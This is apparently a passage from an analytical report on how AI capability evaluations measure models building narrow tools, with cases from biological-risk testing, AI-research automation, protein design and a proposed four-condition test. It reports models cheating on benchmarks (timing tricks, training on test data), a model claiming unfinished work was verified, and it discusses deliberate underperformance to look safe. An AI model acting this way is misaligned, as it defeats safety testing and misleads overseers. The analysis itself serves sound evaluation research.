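Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, and the Dyno tests are relevant to the one for new weapons. To apply that threshold in April, Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview could significantly help capable attackers cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. It decided that the model could not, mainly because experts found its open-ended scientific reasoning and its judgment about which ideas to pursue too weak. The Dyno result suggested that the model could help teams design better sequences, but Anthropic treated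 this result as a supplement to the work with human experts.

By June, the threshold had been reworded to cover models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. It listed the virus-shell test among the three strongest pieces of evidence that the model did meet the threshold. It did not list the RNA test, which is the clearer test of building and the only one of the two with a human baseline.

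The strongest signal came from a planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. If the two kinds of team were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places 20% of the time, so this could easily be luck. All six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model improved their plans. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better.

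Anthropic now describes its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a judgment about biological risk. This is reasonable for a test of one step in a long project. If a project has k steps that all have to succeed, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles P, but P stays near zero if any other step is almost certain to fail. A good sequence predictor raises the chance of success at only one step.

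Under the same formula, a model that builds a better predictor gives the full benefit to a team of experts who can already manage the other steps, and almost none to a beginner. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances. A threshold based on whether a model can replace a specialist doesn't capture that kind of help well, so a strong result on a building test may worry the company without changing its conclusion about whether the model meets the threshold.

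### Tests of using existing tools

Most other biological tests of agents involve existing tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two reasons to worry about agents with such tools. The agents may let people use the tools without the expertise normally required, and they may let skilled users combine the tools to develop more advanced threats. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, cites a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019, so testers have good reason to begin by testing whether agents can use the tools already available.

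*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* has agents use specialized protein models in a design task with both beneficial and harmful applications. The agents have to find the right protein data, plan an approach, run one existing model to generate candidates and interpret another model's predictions about them. Three of the six models tested refused every task. The other three were inconsistent at planning and at applying biological knowledge when using the tools.

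The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether agents could choose a tool and whether they could operate it. Seven agents with web access first answered 61 questions about which tool suits a given purpose. Many scored around 80% when a question described only a function, but most scores fell to between 30% and 70% when it described a project with a goal. Refusals explain part of the drop, but even models that answered nearly every question did worse on the project questions.

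The agents then had to run two existing tools from their code repositories, one that makes predictions about viruses and one that designs proteins. They usually found the right functions but made mistakes with the data, such as submitting a protein of the wrong length. Grok often gave up on the protein tool when it found no graphics card, although its instructions said the computer didn't need one. It then wrote simple code of its own as a "demonstration."

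That last failure is as close as the study comes to building. Lee and colleagues scored whether the agents had operated the tools sensibly and did not check whether the resulting proteins would work. They say the results don't indicate that the agents can engineer proteins from start to finish, and call for targeted tests of agents' design abilities. An agent could get full marks without being able to make either tool, and would get no credit for being able to train a better predictor than the existing one.

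SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) partly tests building. It gives agents three tasks that require both biology and programming. In one, the agent writes a script that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA. The script is the artifact, and the testers run it in a simulator. A language model can't do physical lab work, so there is no version of this task in which it joins the DNA itself.

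Experts with a doctorate or similar experience attempted the tasks without AI help, for a total of 175 hours. They averaged 0.20 on the robot task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores in all ten runs. On the other two tasks, which involve designing DNA fragments, the experts averaged 0.33 and 0.22. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. But the experts spent an average of about five hours per attempt, which was the limit, so many of them may have run out of time.

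The robot scripts also worked in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for three experiments, and whenever a script failed to load, a person gave the model the exact error messages. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in the simulator, probably because the model often didn't check its scripts there, whereas in the laboratory a person kept running them until the errors were gone.

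Even so, the robot script is fairly simple to build. The procedure is in textbooks and the robot's commands are in a public manual, so the agent only has to put known steps into code. The models did worst on the task with no published method. The Dyno test demands more of a builder, because the predictor's accuracy has to come from data the model has never seen.

### AI research, where building is the danger

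Companies treat the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, because AI that builds better AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's threshold is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, such as by doubling its pace, and automation is probably the cause.

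OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at a model that helps each of the company's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level required either a superhuman research agent or a sustained period in which producing a new generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one level for models whose use had already substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for models that could do the whole job of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost. All three companies define the danger by its effect on research, and none names a particular thing that a model would have to build.

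Anthropic does have building tests for AI research, and models have mostly outgrown them. The card for Mythos Preview gives these results, with the time a skilled person would need to reach a certain level:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× in 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
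| Speed up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

The forecasting model, the robot's controller and the compiler are all narrow systems, so the results are fairly direct evidence that a general model can build such systems, and can build some of them as well as a person could in a week. But Anthropic doesn't use the results to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, because the tests were designed to identify models that clearly couldn't automate AI research. A model that passes may or may not be able to.

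Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In one task, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the test data and trained its model on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores.

Because the tests are saturated, the decision relies on more subjective evidence. In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance that it could after three more months of work on its harness. In another survey, technical staff estimated about a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as a power of productivity (progress = productivity^e), that estimate implies e ≈ 0.19, and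 a fourfold gain speeds progress up by only about 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 40-fold estimate, which Anthropic doesn't derive in its card.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic also looked at 886 everyday uses of the model within the company. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Such faults matter a great deal in a colleague but less in a tool builder whose work someone else will test, so a model could be far from replacing a researcher and still be very good at making tools for one. Anthropic accepts that a model might greatly accelerate research through narrow abilities alone, but considers this unlikely and expects to notice if it happens.

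Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5, and again in September for Mythos 5.1, when it noted early signs of a possible acceleration. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, days after METR published its assessment of the company, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

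No building test could have settled that question, because the statement is a forecast about models that don't exist yet, and a test measures only the model being tested. Scores that keep rising from one model to the next can support such a forecast, but a saturated suite stops providing that information when the company needs it most.

Elicitation also affects these scores. Claude Opus 4.6 sped up the low-level program by a factor of 427 in an experimental harness, compared with 190 in the standard one. With the better harness, the older model beat Mythos Preview's 399. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should adapt the tools, harness and computing budget to avoid underestimating a model and to match what a realistic attacker could get out of it. The code doesn't explicitly require building tests, but a realistic attacker can ask a model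 to write a program or train a predictor, so an evaluation that rules this out seems inconsistent with that standard.

### Harmless stand-ins

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful one. The Dyno tests are proxies because they use material from gene therapy. Proxy tests are safer to run, and testers can share the results with outsiders.

Proxy tasks also avoid refusals. In *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every attempt at the most sensitive task, so their scores on it don't measure their ability. Companies can test a version of the model without its safeguards, but Anthropic found that even that version occasionally refused or held back on sensitive biology. The Dyno tasks didn't cause these problems, and Anthropic could run them on the finished model.

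Building skill may transfer because much of the work is the same whatever a sequence does. The builder still has to look for patterns in the data, choose a suitable model and avoid overfitting. Anthropic uses the RNA task because sequence design is an early step in many projects, so progress at it would matter for all of them.

But Dyno also supplies the measurements, the scoring and a well-defined goal. Someone with harmful aims would have to find or produce the data and would have no company to grade the results. A high proxy score is therefore good evidence that a model can do the engineering, but weak evidence that it could obtain the data, define the goal or judge the results without that help. A low score can also mislead if the proxy is harder than the real task or gives the model less time than an attacker would.

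The RAND study offers a small check on whether success at a harmless task predicts success at a sensitive one. Its agents used the same protein-design tool, with nearly the same instructions, on a fluorescent protein and on a protein from an influenza virus. Success with the harmless fluorescent protein was an unreliable guide to success with the viral one, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the viral version or ran into content filters, and the models that did attempt it had to combine data from two databases instead of one, which they often failed to do. More detailed instructions helped with the fluorescent protein but seemed to make results worse with the viral one. This test involved using a tool, where less can go wrong than in building one.

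A dangerous subject doesn't by itself make a task a better measure. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test in which models try to design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. The automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that wouldn't, so Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect real ability. The Dyno test has a harmless subject, but it compares predictions with laboratory measurements, which probably matters more for judging whether a model can build a working predictor.

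## What is observed when agents work outside benchmarks

Benchmark rules usually determine whether an agent has to build something, while in ordinary work the agent or the person instructing it decides. Reports of ordinary work are therefore a rare source of evidence on how often agents build specialized systems when they could use existing ones or do the job themselves. Most of these reports come from the companies that sell the models, and almost none include a control group.

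### Designing proteins with other people's models

In the case with the most published detail, the agents mainly used existing tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview design *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein.

The runs lasted 24 or 48 hours, and the models delivered 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound, without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. One of the 16 targets clumped in the tests and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one binder.

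Claude designed these proteins by installing open-source models from their public repositories and running them on rented graphics cards, rather than by relying on its own knowledge of biology. Ten of these models generated the protein structures behind the tested designs. Others chose the amino acids or predicted which designs would bind. Claude decided which part of the target to aim for, how to divide the work among the models, when to try another round of improvements, and which 30 designs to submit. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, judged it "at least expert-level at orchestrating protein design tools." That is a much stronger result than in the RAND study, where agents often mishandled the data for just two biological tools.

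Claude also had extensive instructions, about 16,000 words long, which listed suitable tools for each stage and required at least 50 structures per target from each of seven structure-generating models. About two-thirds of the text covered practical matters, such as how to use the computing budget, supervise sub-agents and check results. Anthropic revised those parts over a series of test campaigns until Claude reliably kept working for the full time.

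The instructions supplied the ranking method too. Three existing models each predicted how a design would sit against its target, and Claude had to rank the designs by

score = average over the three models of [0.8 · z(confidence) + 0.2 · z(agreement)]

Confidence measures how strongly the model predicts that the two proteins bind, and agreement measures how closely its prediction matches the intended position. The function z puts both measures on a common scale by subtracting each measure's average for that target and dividing by its standard deviation. On 3,532 older designs with known results, this score reached an average precision of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3, a leading structure predictor. A perfect ranking, with every binder above every failure, would have an average precision of 1.

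The campaigns can't show whether Claude would have trained its own protein-design model, because it was instructed to use existing ones. That was probably the right choice anyway, since good models were free to download and training a better one would have taken a lot of data.

The results varied with the setup:

| Runs | Targets with results | Computing budget per target | Designs tested | Share that bound |
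|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 13 | about $3,600 | 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 13 | about $3,600 | 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | $10,000 | 450 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | $10,000 | 90 | about 4% |

Anthropic's headline range of 22% to 35% leaves out the last row, whose figures come from subtracting the other three rows from the total of 354. A low rate in that row isn't surprising, because one of its two targets was TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several expert groups had struggled with. Opus found binders for TNFα, but Mythos Preview didn't. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had almost three times the computing budget per target and a slightly different set of targets, so the extra focus may not explain the gain.

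Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these rates with the 10–15% typical today. That figure comes from a public database covering other targets and, in many cases, older tools. An open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 is a closer comparison. In the competition, 9 of 245 designs bound (3.7%), compared with 28 of Claude's 90 (31%).

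Claude's best RBX1 design also bound more tightly. Laboratories measure this by the dissociation constant, K_D, which is lower for tighter binding. In the simplest model, the share of binder molecules that hold a target molecule is

share = c / (c + K_D)

where c is the concentration of free target. Claude's best design had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar, and the competition's winner had 45 when the laboratory measured it again on the same plate. At a target concentration of 10 nanomolar, about 72% of Claude's binders would be occupied and about 18% of the winner's.

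Competition entrants are still not a control group, since many probably had less computing power or time. A better control would be a protein engineer with the same instructions, tools and budget. Another useful comparison would be a fixed script that runs the same tools at their default settings. If the script found nearly as many binders, most of the credit would belong to the protein models and the people who wrote the instructions, rather than to Claude's decisions.

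A newer model did better still with the same kind of tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs across 12 targets bound. On three targets, its binders bound ten times as tightly as the best competition designs. But for one of the three, the comparison excludes a competition entry that attached to a different part of the protein and bound about as tightly as Claude's best.

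### Models that built something themselves

The same announcement includes a clear case of tool building. Fable 5.1 trained a neural network to map the elevation of a third of Venus from radar images that NASA's Magellan mission took more than 30 years ago. A better map already existed for a fifth of the planet, and it presumably supplied the network's training examples. The new map shows details two to three kilometers across, compared with 10 to 20 kilometers in the older data, and its heights are up to 25% more accurate. Anthropic released the map to help NASA and the European Space Agency choose what to study on their next missions.

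The model could hardly have done this task directly. Venus has a surface of about 460 million square kilometers, so mapping a third of it at this level of detail takes 17 to 38 million heights. At the 5 cents per answer assumed earlier for the retailer's photographs, having a language model read them would cost at least $850,000, and it would probably do it badly. The network is a narrow system, useful for one kind of image of one planet. The "up to 25%" figure describes the best case, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how it measured accuracy, or whether Fable or a person had the idea of training a network.

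A few months earlier, Anthropic described a similar project in genomics. Over more than a week, with only high-level input from people, Claude Mythos 5 collected data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. It then designed and trained a model that finds cells with the same role in distantly related animals. This model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. The published model is a useful human baseline, but if its makers built it for a wider range of uses, the comparison favors Claude's more specialized model, as happened with the function-calling models in PostTrainBench.

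Models have also improved existing tools. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models so that they ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs, which cut their computing time by 29% to 60%. Anthropic says that Mythos took days to do this work, and that a team of performance engineers would normally need weeks.

In a smaller example, an agent came closer to deciding for itself to build a tool. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a prompt of about two sentences and the raw files from a laboratory instrument that measures chemical purity. The files were in an undocumented format that only the manufacturer's software is meant to read. Opus worked out the format, wrote code to read it, and checked the code by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%, and handed over the code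 for reuse. Opus had little choice but to write a reader, because it didn't have the manufacturer's software. This was only one sample, but it suggests building a small tool can be an ordinary step in doing a task, which a test that separates the two would miss.

The main weakness of these cases is that a company chose them. If Anthropic had tried 20 such projects, each with a 15% chance of an impressive result, it would have had a 96% chance of at least one success to announce. The Venus map and the cell model are good evidence that a general model can build narrow systems of this kind, which may be all a safety tester needs to know, but they don't show how often it would succeed. The protein campaigns are more informative about success rates because Shanehsazzadeh reports the result for every design, including all 90 failures against one bacterial protein.

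### Everyday research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) avoids some of this selection by measuring how the company's researchers use agents day to day. It sorts the text that agents produced by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. It kept growing through August, as did technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. Agents at OpenAI therefore build a great deal, though most of what they build is probably parts of larger systems, and few of those parts would count as narrow systems on their own.

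On November 18, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title that estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

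Success also depended heavily on the type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the November report, treats the other 75% as failures, but agents probably finished some of those tasks after a person stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

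The 25% looks surprisingly low beside the result in Singularity-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5 wrote serving software that beat a widely used human-built program. But the models were different, and so were the tasks. In the benchmark, the agent started from scratch and had a clear score to improve. At OpenAI, an agent presumably has to change a large system that engineers have already optimized, without breaking anything else. A model that can build a good new tool may be much less useful for improving a complicated one that other people depend on.

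OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers delegate to agents. If agents always succeeded at 60% of clearly described tasks and 10% of vague ones, raising the share of clear tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The actual shift was probably in the other direction, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, so much of the gain is likely real. But the September report used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the trend.

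### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (2026) wrote in July that the ideal way to measure how much agents speed up research would be to have some researchers work with them and others without, but that this is very hard to do accurately. Surveying staff is easier but less reliable. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because its employee survey was small and framed in a way that made answers hard to interpret. The same doubt applies to a survey in OpenAI's November report, in which the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents.

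METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its assessment of the company, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Because METR is independent, this is better evidence than a company's account of itself. Such accounts can understate progress as well as overstate it, and METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

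Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR separated the effect of AI from that of more computing power or staff. There was no comparison company doing the same research without agents.

The estimate also conflicts with Anthropic's view in April that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain its staff reported. Agents may have become vastly more useful in half a year, or doubling the pace may take a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic assumed. The pace may also have doubled only on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for.

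An overall rate of progress does not by itself show how well agents build tools. The rate could double because agents build new training environments and faster software, or because they run experiments that people have designed. A safety tester would worry about both, but only the first would show that the agents are good at making tools.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its staff's work and published the results on November 17, 2026, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI graded the work by hand, giving GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, even though the two are roughly tied on its index of benchmark results.

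On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That bias is a serious fault in a builder, who has to decide whether a tool is good enough. The coding agents that overrated their own chess engines had the same problem.

Epoch AI didn't ask the models to build narrow systems, so its results are only indirect evidence about tool building. But whether to build a tool is a choice of approach, and a model that settles for its first idea may label thousands of photographs one at a time without considering a classifier. In the protein campaigns, much of that choice was already settled in the 16,000 words of instructions. Without such instructions, a model might build far less than it could. Someone who knows the field can largely make up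 for that by telling the model what kind of tool to build and how to test it.

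## What the existing evaluations miss, and a test that would measure it

Of the evaluations described so far, Anthropic's virus-shell test comes closest to a full comparison between doing a task and building a tool for it. The same models tried reasoning, an existing tool and a tool they had trained themselves. However, they could not choose among the three, and they had a computer even when they were supposed to rely on reasoning. The Brainfuck experiment by Sharma and colleagues also compared two routes, but both produced a program.

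Other evaluations cover less of the comparison. The table rates nine of them on eight points, and a dash marks a point left unrated.

| Evaluation | Same model also scored directly | Model chooses whether to build | Compared with the best existing narrow system | Artifact tested apart from its builder | Model gathers data and defines the problem | Building and running costs both counted | Outside language models and prediction contests | Known recipe ruled out |
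|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| RE-Bench | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| PostTrainBench | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| PreTrainBench | No | No | – | – | – | – | No | No |
| InnovationEval | No | No | Partly | – | No | No | No | Partly |
| Singularity-Bench | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
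| AppSci-Bench | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Connect Four study | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Dyno RNA task | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. In the third column, "Partly" covers comparisons with people's attempts, a published method or general-purpose software. The Dyno task gets "Partly" for choice because a model could fill in the predictions using its own judgment.

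The last column is strict because an agent can follow a known recipe even when the data are secret. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its research problems, which demand new methods, with those in MLE-bench and RE-Bench. InnovationEval comes closest to ruling out known recipes, but it can't do so once models have trained on the target paper, as Owen and Bye found with newer models.

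### How the gaps can mislead

The most common gap is the lack of a direct score, which measures how well the model does the task itself. Without one, a reader can't tell whether building gives a user anything the model couldn't already provide. In the conference version of the PostTrainBench paper, Rank and colleagues report that the best agent now reaches 27.9%, up from 23.2%. That is progress at training small models. But the agents' own models are far larger and would almost certainly answer most of the test questions better than the models they trained, so a user who wanted the answers would do better to ask the agent directly. A low building score can also mislead, because the model may do a dangerous task well by itself.

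Telling the model to build a tool is almost as common. The resulting score is relevant to misuse but a poor guide to what a model would do on its own. Instructions can also lower a score by requiring the wrong kind of tool. In the Connect Four study, an agent that wrote a perfect solver would have built a better player but broken the rules.

A weak comparison can make an ordinary artifact look impressive. In *AUTOEMBED* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026), four agents trained text embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that software can find those with similar meanings. Each run lasted up to ten hours on one H100. When the agents started with a raw encoder, they raised its score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8, and the best result was within 1.5 points of a published model of the same size. When they started with a strong embedding model, none meaningfully improved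 it.

The experiment with the strong model suggests that the agents mostly couldn't improve on the tools people use now, despite the gain of more than 20 points. Some agents did better at adapting a model to a particular field, with gains of up to 8.5 points. The near-tie with the published model includes a 14-point deficit at retrieval, one of the main uses of such models.

Most of these evaluations also give the agent a well-defined problem, usually about AI, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can build tools for other fields. AppSci-Bench does make the builder ask a client what is needed. But its scores can understate the builder's ability, because a real user who knows the requirements can state them and will probably get a better tool.

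These evaluations also omit cost figures needed to work out how many uses would make building worthwhile. Rank and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues report the cost of building the artifact, but not the cost of each answer from it. Zhou and colleagues count running costs in the serving task, but their dollar totals for building leave out the graphics cards, which ran for about 350 hours per agent.

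### A test with four conditions

A better test would give one model the same task under four conditions, with the same labeled examples, practice feedback and total budget in each.

In the *direct* condition, the model answers every hidden case itself. It can practice on the examples and keep notes, but it can't run code, because a model with a computer may build a small tool without anyone noticing.

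In the *build* condition, the model works as an agent and hands over an artifact, which the testers run on a machine with no network connection. If the artifact includes a language model, the testers have to say which one.

In the *free-choice* condition, the model can use either method or combine them. The testers tell it how many cases there will be and what computing and answers cost, so that it can choose sensibly. They then read the transcripts to find out how often it built a tool.

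In the *existing-tool* condition, the model gets the best tool an ordinary user could obtain and its documentation. A specialist also runs the tool, and evaluators report the higher score. Otherwise, if the model used the tool poorly, its own artifact would look better by comparison, as may have happened with ESM-2 in the virus-shell test.

The budget should be set in dollars, be large enough for a complete build, and cover tokens, computing, any data the agent buys, and the cost of answering the hidden cases. Testers should repeat the test at several budgets, each a few times larger than the last. When an agent stops early, the harness should display the remaining time and money and prompt it to continue.

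The hidden cases should ideally not exist until the last build is over. Testers can often arrange this by using new measurements, new documents or freshly generated games, and then no artifact can contain the answers. If the model gets a share p of n cases right, the standard error from the choice of cases is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 2,000 cases, this is at most about 1.1 percentage points. A second, smaller set from a different source would show whether the artifact still works when conditions change.

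To measure how much the score depends on what the user supplies, the testers can also run the build condition without the labeled examples or a scoring rule, so that the model has to find data and decide what counts as success. A large drop in score would mean the model mainly helps people who already know the field.

Builds vary more than direct answers, so ten builds and three direct runs would be a reasonable start. The testers should publish every build's score and ask the builder to pick its best artifact before anyone sees the hidden results. Picking the artifact with the highest hidden score afterward would reward luck.

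Builders may be fairly good at telling whether a revision helped, even though they misjudge how good their artifacts are. Srivastava and colleagues followed 24 rounds of revision by Claude Opus 4.8. Its own test score and the hidden score both changed in 11 rounds, and they moved in the same direction in ten of those. In another six rounds, its own score rose but the hidden score didn't change, so it accepted some revisions that didn't help.

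Let D, B, O and T be the average scores for direct work, building, free choice and the existing tool. Three differences are worth reporting alongside them:

gain from building = B − D

gain over the existing tool = B − T

loss from choosing = max(D, B) − O

The last can be negative if the model does better by combining its own judgment with a tool. A test report should also give the range of build scores, how often the model chose to build, the number of runs that broke the rules, and the costs K, d and a from the break-even formula.

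### An invented example

Suppose a company worries that people could use its model to unmask anonymous writers. The example and its numbers are invented. The task is to match an anonymous post to its author among 1,000 volunteers, using 20 earlier posts by each. The company's policy requires extra safeguards if the model gets at least 50% right. The volunteers write 2,000 new posts after the last build is finished, and each run has a budget of $500.

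| Condition | Posts matched correctly | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22% | $400 |
| Build and hand over | 71% | $304 |
| Free choice | 37% | $371 |
| Best existing tool | 45% | $10 |

A company with only the direct score would conclude that the model was well below the threshold and release it without extra safeguards. The free-choice score would support the same conclusion, and would even make the model look less useful than a tool people already have.

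The build score changes the judgment, and the company should treat the model as over the threshold for misuse. The matching programs the model writes get 71% right on average, 49 points more than the model gets directly and 26 more than the existing tool. Eight of the ten programs scored between 72% and 81%, and the other two scored under 50%. A stalker could easily tell which ones worked by testing them on posts with known authors.

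The free-choice score is still informative about how a model acts alone. This model averaged 37% because it built a program in only three of its ten free runs and read the posts itself in the other seven. A program costs $300 to build and $0.002 per answer, while each direct answer costs $0.20, so building becomes cheaper at the 1,516th post. With 2,000 posts to match, the model usually chose a method that was both worse and more expensive. That might slightly reassure the company about the model unmasking people on its own initiative, but a better prompt or a later model could easily correct that choice.

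If the existing tool had scored 75%, the model's programs would have added little to what a stalker could already do, and the company would have had less reason to restrict the model because of them. But the model would still have shown that it can build programs for a task it can't do itself, which is what matters for a measure of generality.

### Cost

At these prices, three direct runs, ten builds, ten free runs and three runs with the existing tool would cost about $8,000, not counting pay for staff and volunteers. That is much more than a quiz costs, but a company that trains frontier models can afford it for the few abilities it is most worried about.

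Larger artifacts cost much more to build. OpenRSI, an open research group preparing a benchmark of AI development, plans a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run and a post-training task that takes 20,864. At the $2.50 to $3 per hour that Rank and colleagues assume for renting an H100, a single run would cost roughly $46,000 to $63,000, so ten builds could cost more than half a million dollars. Most narrow systems need far less computing.

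Testers can also save money by running the cheapest conditions first. If the direct score is already over the threshold, the safety question is settled. If a cheap build scores over the threshold, testers don't need to pay for an expensive one. They need the full test only when the early scores are below the threshold and the company wants to rely on them.

### Variation between runs

An agent makes many decisions in a long run, and an early one can change everything after it, so results vary from run to run. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation, together with the cost of long runs, as a main obstacle to studying agents. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6's function-calling score had a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

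How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. If builds have a standard deviation of s points and the testers want a gap of g points to be at least two standard errors wide, they need about

k = (2s/g)²

builds, ignoring the smaller error in the direct score. With s = 17.8, a 5-point gap takes 51 builds and a 20-point gap takes four. A gap of 49 points, as in the invented example, would be visible with almost any number. The test is therefore practical for finding large differences between building and doing, which are the ones that could change a safety decision, and impractical for ranking models that are nearly equal.

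Repeating one task also doesn't show how a model would do on others. A company worried about one particular ability should run many builds of one tool, but someone measuring generality would learn more from two builds in each of five fields than from ten builds in one.

### Dependence on the budget

Results at one time limit may not hold at another. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and are scored on how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record they close. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had closed about 28% and Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's own harness, about 24%. After roughly three and a half days, Kimi K3 had reached 52% and Sol Pro only 34%. Fable 5 went from about 41% after a day to 82% after nearly nine days, so a one-day test would have missed about half of its eventual progress.

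More resources don't always help. In Girit and colleagues' experiment, agents had to learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Fable 5 did best when the limit was low but didn't improve at the highest limit, where it performed about as well as the older Opus 4.6. Sharma and colleagues varied how often agents could run their code before submitting it. With more runs, Opus 4.6 solved more problems, but Haiku 4.5 still solved almost none.

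The choice of measure can matter as much as the budget. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models design experiments, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Progress has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by how little computing the models need to match an expert. It has doubled only every 14.6 months when measured by their final scores, with no sign of speeding up.

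No single budget is correct, so testers should report scores across a range of budgets. For safety, the relevant scores are those at budgets a realistic attacker could afford. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the testers can afford, they shouldn't treat that score as the model's limit.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could try to appear safe by deliberately doing badly in the build condition and performing normally in the others. Its scores would look like those of a model that is bad at building. The four scores give testers more to compare, but they don't solve this problem.

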